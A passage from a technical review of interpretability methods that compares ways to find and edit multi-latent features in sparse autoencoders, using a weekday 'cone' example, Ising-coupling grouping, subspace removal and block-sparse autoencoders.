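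Defenders of single-latent ablation can also correctly reply that its effect is a fact about the model, whatever the latent represents. In Halpern and Hitchcock's framework, judgments about what is normal affect which events people call causes, but not what would happen under an intervention. If zeroing the Wednesday tile lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.016, that remains true even if the edited activation is extremely unusual. Guo and colleagues proved that ordinary observations can't determine the effect of an edit outside the observed directions, so such measurements are also hard to replace.

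The effect of an edit doesn't measure how important the concept is to the model. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish the factors that someone could change to affect an outcome from those that would make suitable targets for intervention. The score of 0.016 shows that the Wednesday tile is a poor target for someone who wants to remove the weekday. The weekday could still be important to the model, because other latents may continue to represent it after the edit.

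## Intervening on the whole feature

To remove the weekday feature when several latents represent it, a researcher has to find all of them, or at least the subspace they share. The researcher must also decide whether to delete the feature or change its value, since these are different experiments.

### Grouping latents by direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* groups latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In the simplest version, Engels and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity is above a threshold and treat each connected set as one group. They expect this to work because an SAE that splits a feature over many latents should have enough similar directions to connect those latents in a chain. They also use spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a network into densely connected parts.

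In the idealized weekday cone with one tile per day, neighboring tiles have a cosine similarity of 0.81, but Monday's and Thursday's tiles have a similarity of 0.05. A threshold of 0.8 would still group all seven, because each links to its neighbors, but a threshold of 0.85 would leave every tile on its own. The method also fails on compact capture, because the three latents that surround the ring at 120-degree intervals have a pairwise cosine similarity of −0.2, so no positive threshold would link them.

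The GPT-2 groups for weekdays, years and months, which ranked near the top for irreducibility, contain 9, 10 and 16 latents, according to Dalili and Mahdavi. So grouping by direction can find real circular features, but a high rank doesn't show that a group is complete. In Dalili and Mahdavi's Mistral example, zeroing only the twelve most important month latents would leave 72% of the group's total activation.

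### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues ignore directions and look at which latents are active together. They set $s_i$ to $+1$ when latent $i$ is active and to $-1$ when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct relation between two latents. Its meaning is easiest to see from the odds that latent $i$ is active, given the state of all the others:

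$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1)}{P(s_i=-1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,s_j.$$

When latent $j$ switches from inactive to active, the log-odds for latent $i$ change by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero, latent $j$ gives no information about latent $i$ beyond what the other latents give.

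The fields correct for how often each latent is active. In a simpler count of how often two latents are active together, a latent that is active on nearly every token would seem related to everything. The couplings also leave out indirect relations, such as when two latents are active together only because each tends to be active with a third.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE has divided the feature. In compact capture, the same latents are active on every value, so their couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, one tile's activity rules out the others, so the couplings are strongly negative. Dilution produces a mixture. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group $G$ by its average sign,

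$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}}\sum_{i<j\,\in\,G}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ij}),$$

which is close to 1 for capture, close to −1 for shattering and somewhere between for dilution.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the couplings by fitting a model that predicts each latent from all the others, with a penalty on large couplings. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.
2. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside each group, ignoring the sign. Mutually exclusive tiles can then end up together.
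3. Check that a few principal components account for most of the variation in each group's latents, as they should for a low-dimensional manifold.

How well this works must depend on the text. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a weekday and seven tiles share the weekdays equally. Even if the tiles were independent, two particular tiles would be active together on only one token in 49 million, so ordinary text contains very little evidence that they exclude each other. Text containing only weekday names would make the exclusion obvious but would hide a compact group, because its latents would be active on every token. A mixture of weekday names and other words would reveal both kinds of group, but a researcher can only prepare such a mixture for a concept they already suspect is split across latents.

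### How well the groupings work

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents in Llama-3.1-8B:

- the cosine similarity of the decoder directions;
- the probability that one latent is active when the other is;
- the correlation between the latents' values;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often they would be by chance;
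- the Ising coupling.

One test of similarity measures used labeled examples to choose the top three latents for each of three manifolds (colors, weekdays and temperature). A good measure should give high similarity within each set of three and low similarity between sets. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the sets best, while cosine similarity and correlation did not separate them.

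This very small test contains only nine latents, all chosen because they respond strongly to one of the three concepts, whereas a real search has to find such latents among tens of thousands of others. The test may also be unfair to cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues used to build chains. Monday's and Thursday's tiles look unrelated when the tiles between them are missing, as they may be here, with only three latents per manifold.

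The test gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability. Conditional probability is zero for two tiles that are never active together, just as it is for many unrelated latents, so its success suggests that the latents in this test did overlap. The Ising model's main advantage is that it can use negative couplings to group tiles that don't overlap, and the test on these nine latents probably didn't cover that case.

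On a full SAE with 32,768 latents, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias without using labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers don't list weekdays among the recovered groups.

Grouping is least reliable under dilution, and Bhalla and colleagues classify the SAEs they trained on Llama as cases of dilution. Capture and shattering produce clear groups, but under dilution, mixed couplings blur the boundaries, and latents that respond to several things connect groups that should be separate. The researchers call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution".

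### Deleting the feature

Once a researcher has a group $G$, there are two ways to delete what it represents:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j\in G} z_j d_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - QQ^\top x.$$

The left-hand edit sets every latent in the group to zero. The right-hand edit removes everything in the subspace spanned by the latents' decoder directions. The columns of $Q$ form an orthonormal basis for that subspace.

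In the idealized cone with seven tiles, both edits move Wednesday to the tip, where no weekday is present. They differ when the researcher has found only some of the tiles, such as those for Monday, Tuesday and Friday. Zeroing these three leaves Wednesday untouched, but removing the subspace they span deletes all seven days, because any three of the seven directions span the same three-dimensional space. Removing the subspace also deletes any part of the weekday that the SAE left in its error term.

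A result from Bhalla and colleagues suggests that this advantage carries over to real SAEs. They compared several ways to recover the shape of the weekday or color manifold from only its top three latents. Projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder directions preserved the shape better than summing the three latents' contributions.

Removing a subspace also affects every other feature that overlaps with it, and in superposition some of those features may lie largely inside it. Zeroing the group of latents instead avoids much of this damage when the encoder has separated the features well.

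The choice of subspace also determines what the edit deletes. Researchers often use the principal components of the average activations for each value. In the idealized cone, the seven averages have the same height, so they differ only in the plane of the ring. Removing that plane moves Wednesday to the ring's center, which still represents a weekday. The tiles' decoder directions also span the height, so removing their subspace moves Wednesday to the cone's tip.

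### Deleting the character count

Gurnee and colleagues removed a subspace of this kind at a single early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They averaged the activations for each character count, found the top principal components of those averages, and zeroed out the activation's coordinates along them. For comparison, they removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions.

Removing the character-count subspace greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. This is expected if the subspace encodes the current position in the line and little else. The comparison between line breaks and other tokens is more informative than the comparison with random subspaces. A random subspace probably contains little that the model uses, so removing it should do little harm no matter where the character count is stored.

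Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace found from latents or principal components belongs to only one feature, because many other features could share it in superposition. They consider the experiment more justified for character count because almost every token has one, so the subspace is nearly always in use. Sharing works best for features that are rarely present together. Weekdays are rare, so by the same reasoning their subspace is a much better candidate for sharing. Averaging the effect over all other tokens could also hide serious damage to a rare feature.

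The experiment removed a subspace rather than zeroing the ten character-count latents, so it doesn't show whether zeroing all ten would have worked as well.

### Replacing one value with another

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count without deleting it. Their prompt was text with lines of at most 50 characters, in which the last line had reached 42 and the next word was "aluminum". With a space, this word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. They replaced the average activation for the original count, $\mu_{42}$, with the average for another count $c$:

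$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

They tried a range of counts, using either the full difference between the averages or only the part of it that lies in the six-dimensional character-count subspace. The six-dimensional edit was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Compared with the deletion, this is stronger evidence that the subspace represents the count, because random damage would be unlikely to make the model act as though the line had a particular different length.

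They made this change at three neighboring layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They set the count on "also" six characters lower to keep the two counts consistent. A single edit can leave the original value in other parts of the model, and this conflict might weaken the edit's effect.

Subtracting the old day's average and adding the new day's preserves the other details specific to the prompt, whereas the circular-probe experiment set everything outside the circle to its average. The swap is less accurate when the original activation is unusual. If a Wednesday in the idealized cone has only 80% of the usual intensity, subtracting the average Wednesday removes more than was there. Adding the average Friday then gives a point 11 degrees past Friday, which is still closer to Friday than to any other day.

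Leaving out the subtraction can cause a bigger error. Bhalla and colleagues steered a prompt near the manifold's midpoint by adding the target value's offset from the manifold's center. This makes sense for temperature, because a mild day is already close to the center, but no day is close to the center of the weekday ring. Adding Friday's offset to a Wednesday sentence would give a point that represents Thursday instead of Friday and lies 25% outside the ring.

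| Intervention on Wednesday | Result in the idealized cone | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every tile | Tip of the cone | What if there were no weekday? | Missed latents and the error term may keep the day |
| Remove the subspace of the tiles | Tip of the cone | What if there were no weekday? | Damage to other features that overlap with it |
| Remove the plane of the ring | Center of the ring | What if the day were unspecified? | No actual day produces this position |
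| Replace Wednesday's average with Friday's | Friday | What if the day were Friday? | Conflict with copies of Wednesday elsewhere |

### Subspace-aware autoencoders

A researcher wouldn't need to find a group after training if the autoencoder learned groups in the first place. The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi divides its latents into blocks of $r$ numbers. For block $k$, the encoder computes

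$$p_k = E_k x,$$

and a gate keeps the $s$ blocks with the largest length $\|p_k\|$ and sets the rest to zero. The numbers in an active block can be positive or negative, and there is no penalty for using several at once. A circle can therefore fit in one block with two active numbers, without needing separate latents for opposite sides.

Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_*,$$

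where $D_k$ contains the block's decoder directions. The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The penalty pushes the values for unneeded directions to zero, so a block can have room for six dimensions but use only two.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective favors keeping a feature together. Their proof covers a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one block active at a time. If each block has at least as many numbers as the feature has dimensions and $\lambda$ is small enough, every solution with the lowest loss uses one block. For example, on a circle of radius one with $\lambda = 0.1$, one block gives a loss of 0.19. If two blocks each handled an evenly spread half of the points, both would be penalized for two dimensions, and the loss would be 0.36. The L1 penalty,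 by contrast, is lower when the feature is split.

SASAs were trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and compared with existing SAEs that had used twice as many training tokens. One of the tests measured absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a more general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes already adds the same direction. Zeroing the S latent would then have no effect on that word.

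| Measure | GPT-2, standard SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral, standard SAE | Mistral, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| Mean absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

The reduction in GPT-2 is large, but the SAEs differed in more than their use of blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained several types on GPT-2 with the same data and number of tokens. Mean absorption was 26.7% for a ReLU SAE, 11.4% for a TopK SAE and 4.6% for a SASA. About 70% of the improvement from ReLU to SASA therefore came with the change to TopK, which doesn't require blocks. The SASA explained slightly less variance than the TopK SAE (98.9% vs. 99.3%).

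### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues developed three autoencoders on the same principle, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the blocks with the largest length, much like a SASA without the nuclear norm.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.
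- The group-lasso version replaces the fixed number of active blocks with a penalty on each block's length.

The group-lasso version shrinks a block as a whole:

$$z_g \;\to\; \max\!\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\|z_g\|},\,0\right) z_g.$$

With a threshold $\theta$ of 1, a block with the values (3, 4) becomes (2.4, 3.2), which is weaker but points in the same direction. A circular feature for days would therefore still represent the same day. Shrinking each number separately by 1 would give (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction.

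None of the three versions (vanilla, group-lasso and Grassmannian) uses ReLU, because non-negative numbers would confine each block to one part of its subspace. The individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning, since rotating the block's directions and its numbers together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Zeroing one number would therefore delete an arbitrary part of the feature, so it is more natural to zero the entire block.

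On artificial mixtures of manifolds, block-sparse featurizers recovered each manifold much better than a TopK SAE did. Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the SAE could use as many of its best directions as the block had dimensions, so a whole block was not compared with a single latent. The comparison still favors blocks if the SAE needs more latents than that to cover a manifold, but blocks are meant to solve that problem.

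The number of dimensions a block uses depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block for the image model DINOv3. The average block used about three by their main measure, stable rank, which gives most weight to the strongest directions. By another measure, effective rank, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten. This matters for ablation because zeroing a block also deletes its weaker directions, whether or not they belong to the concept.

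Fel and colleagues also intervened on blocks in SDXL, a text-to-image model. They prompted it for a pretzel and fixed the value of a block that represented pretzels during four steps of generation. Different values produced pretzels with different shapes. Moving across a grid of values in other blocks gradually changed the design of a hat or a cup of coffee. The researchers argue that the edited activations stay close to natural ones because they remain in dense regions of the block, but they don't report measuring this.

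### Whether zeroing a block removes a concept

Neither paper appears to test setting a whole block to zero. Dalili and Mahdavi measured reconstruction, absorption and interpretability, and left steering and other interventions to future work. Fel and colleagues gave blocks new values but did not report the effect of zeroing one. Good reconstruction doesn't show what zeroing a block would do, because a block can reconstruct a feature accurately while also containing parts of others.

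In principle, if one block represents the entire weekday feature, it is zero only when no weekday is present or when the weekday is too weak to pass the gate. A tile is also zero when a different weekday is present, so its zero has a less clear meaning.

The block that Dalili and Mahdavi examine most closely doesn't match this ideal. In GPT-2, block 1473 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, and represents all of them with six directions, while the ordinary SAE uses 35 latents for weekdays, months and years. But zeroing the block to remove "Wednesday" would also remove at least part of "March" and "1987", so the ordinary SAE's separate groups of latents might be better for deleting only the weekday.

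Zeroing block 1473 might not remove these concepts completely either. Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 dimensions to account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations for the same kinds of temporal concepts. A block with six directions must therefore miss more than 10% of that variance, and the missing part could include information about the day.

The Grassmannian version has a further problem. Its block contributes

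$$\gamma\, QQ^\top x,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale shared by all blocks. If $\gamma$ is 1, zeroing the block is identical to removing its subspace. The edit then deletes whatever other features have in that subspace, and the warning from Gurnee and colleagues applies in full.

It's also uncertain whether blocks work as well for language models as for image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language would poorly match how language models represent concepts. The results from GPT-2 and Mistral are more encouraging, but they don't include an ablation.

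A direct test would zero a weekday block and measure whether the model can still do weekday arithmetic, and whether a newly trained classifier can still identify the day from the edited activations. It would also have to measure month arithmetic and ordinary text prediction to find out what else the edit removed. Running the same test on an Ising group, a cosine-similarity group and a single latent from an ordinary SAE, with the same model and prompts, would show whether learning the group during training makes removal cleaner.
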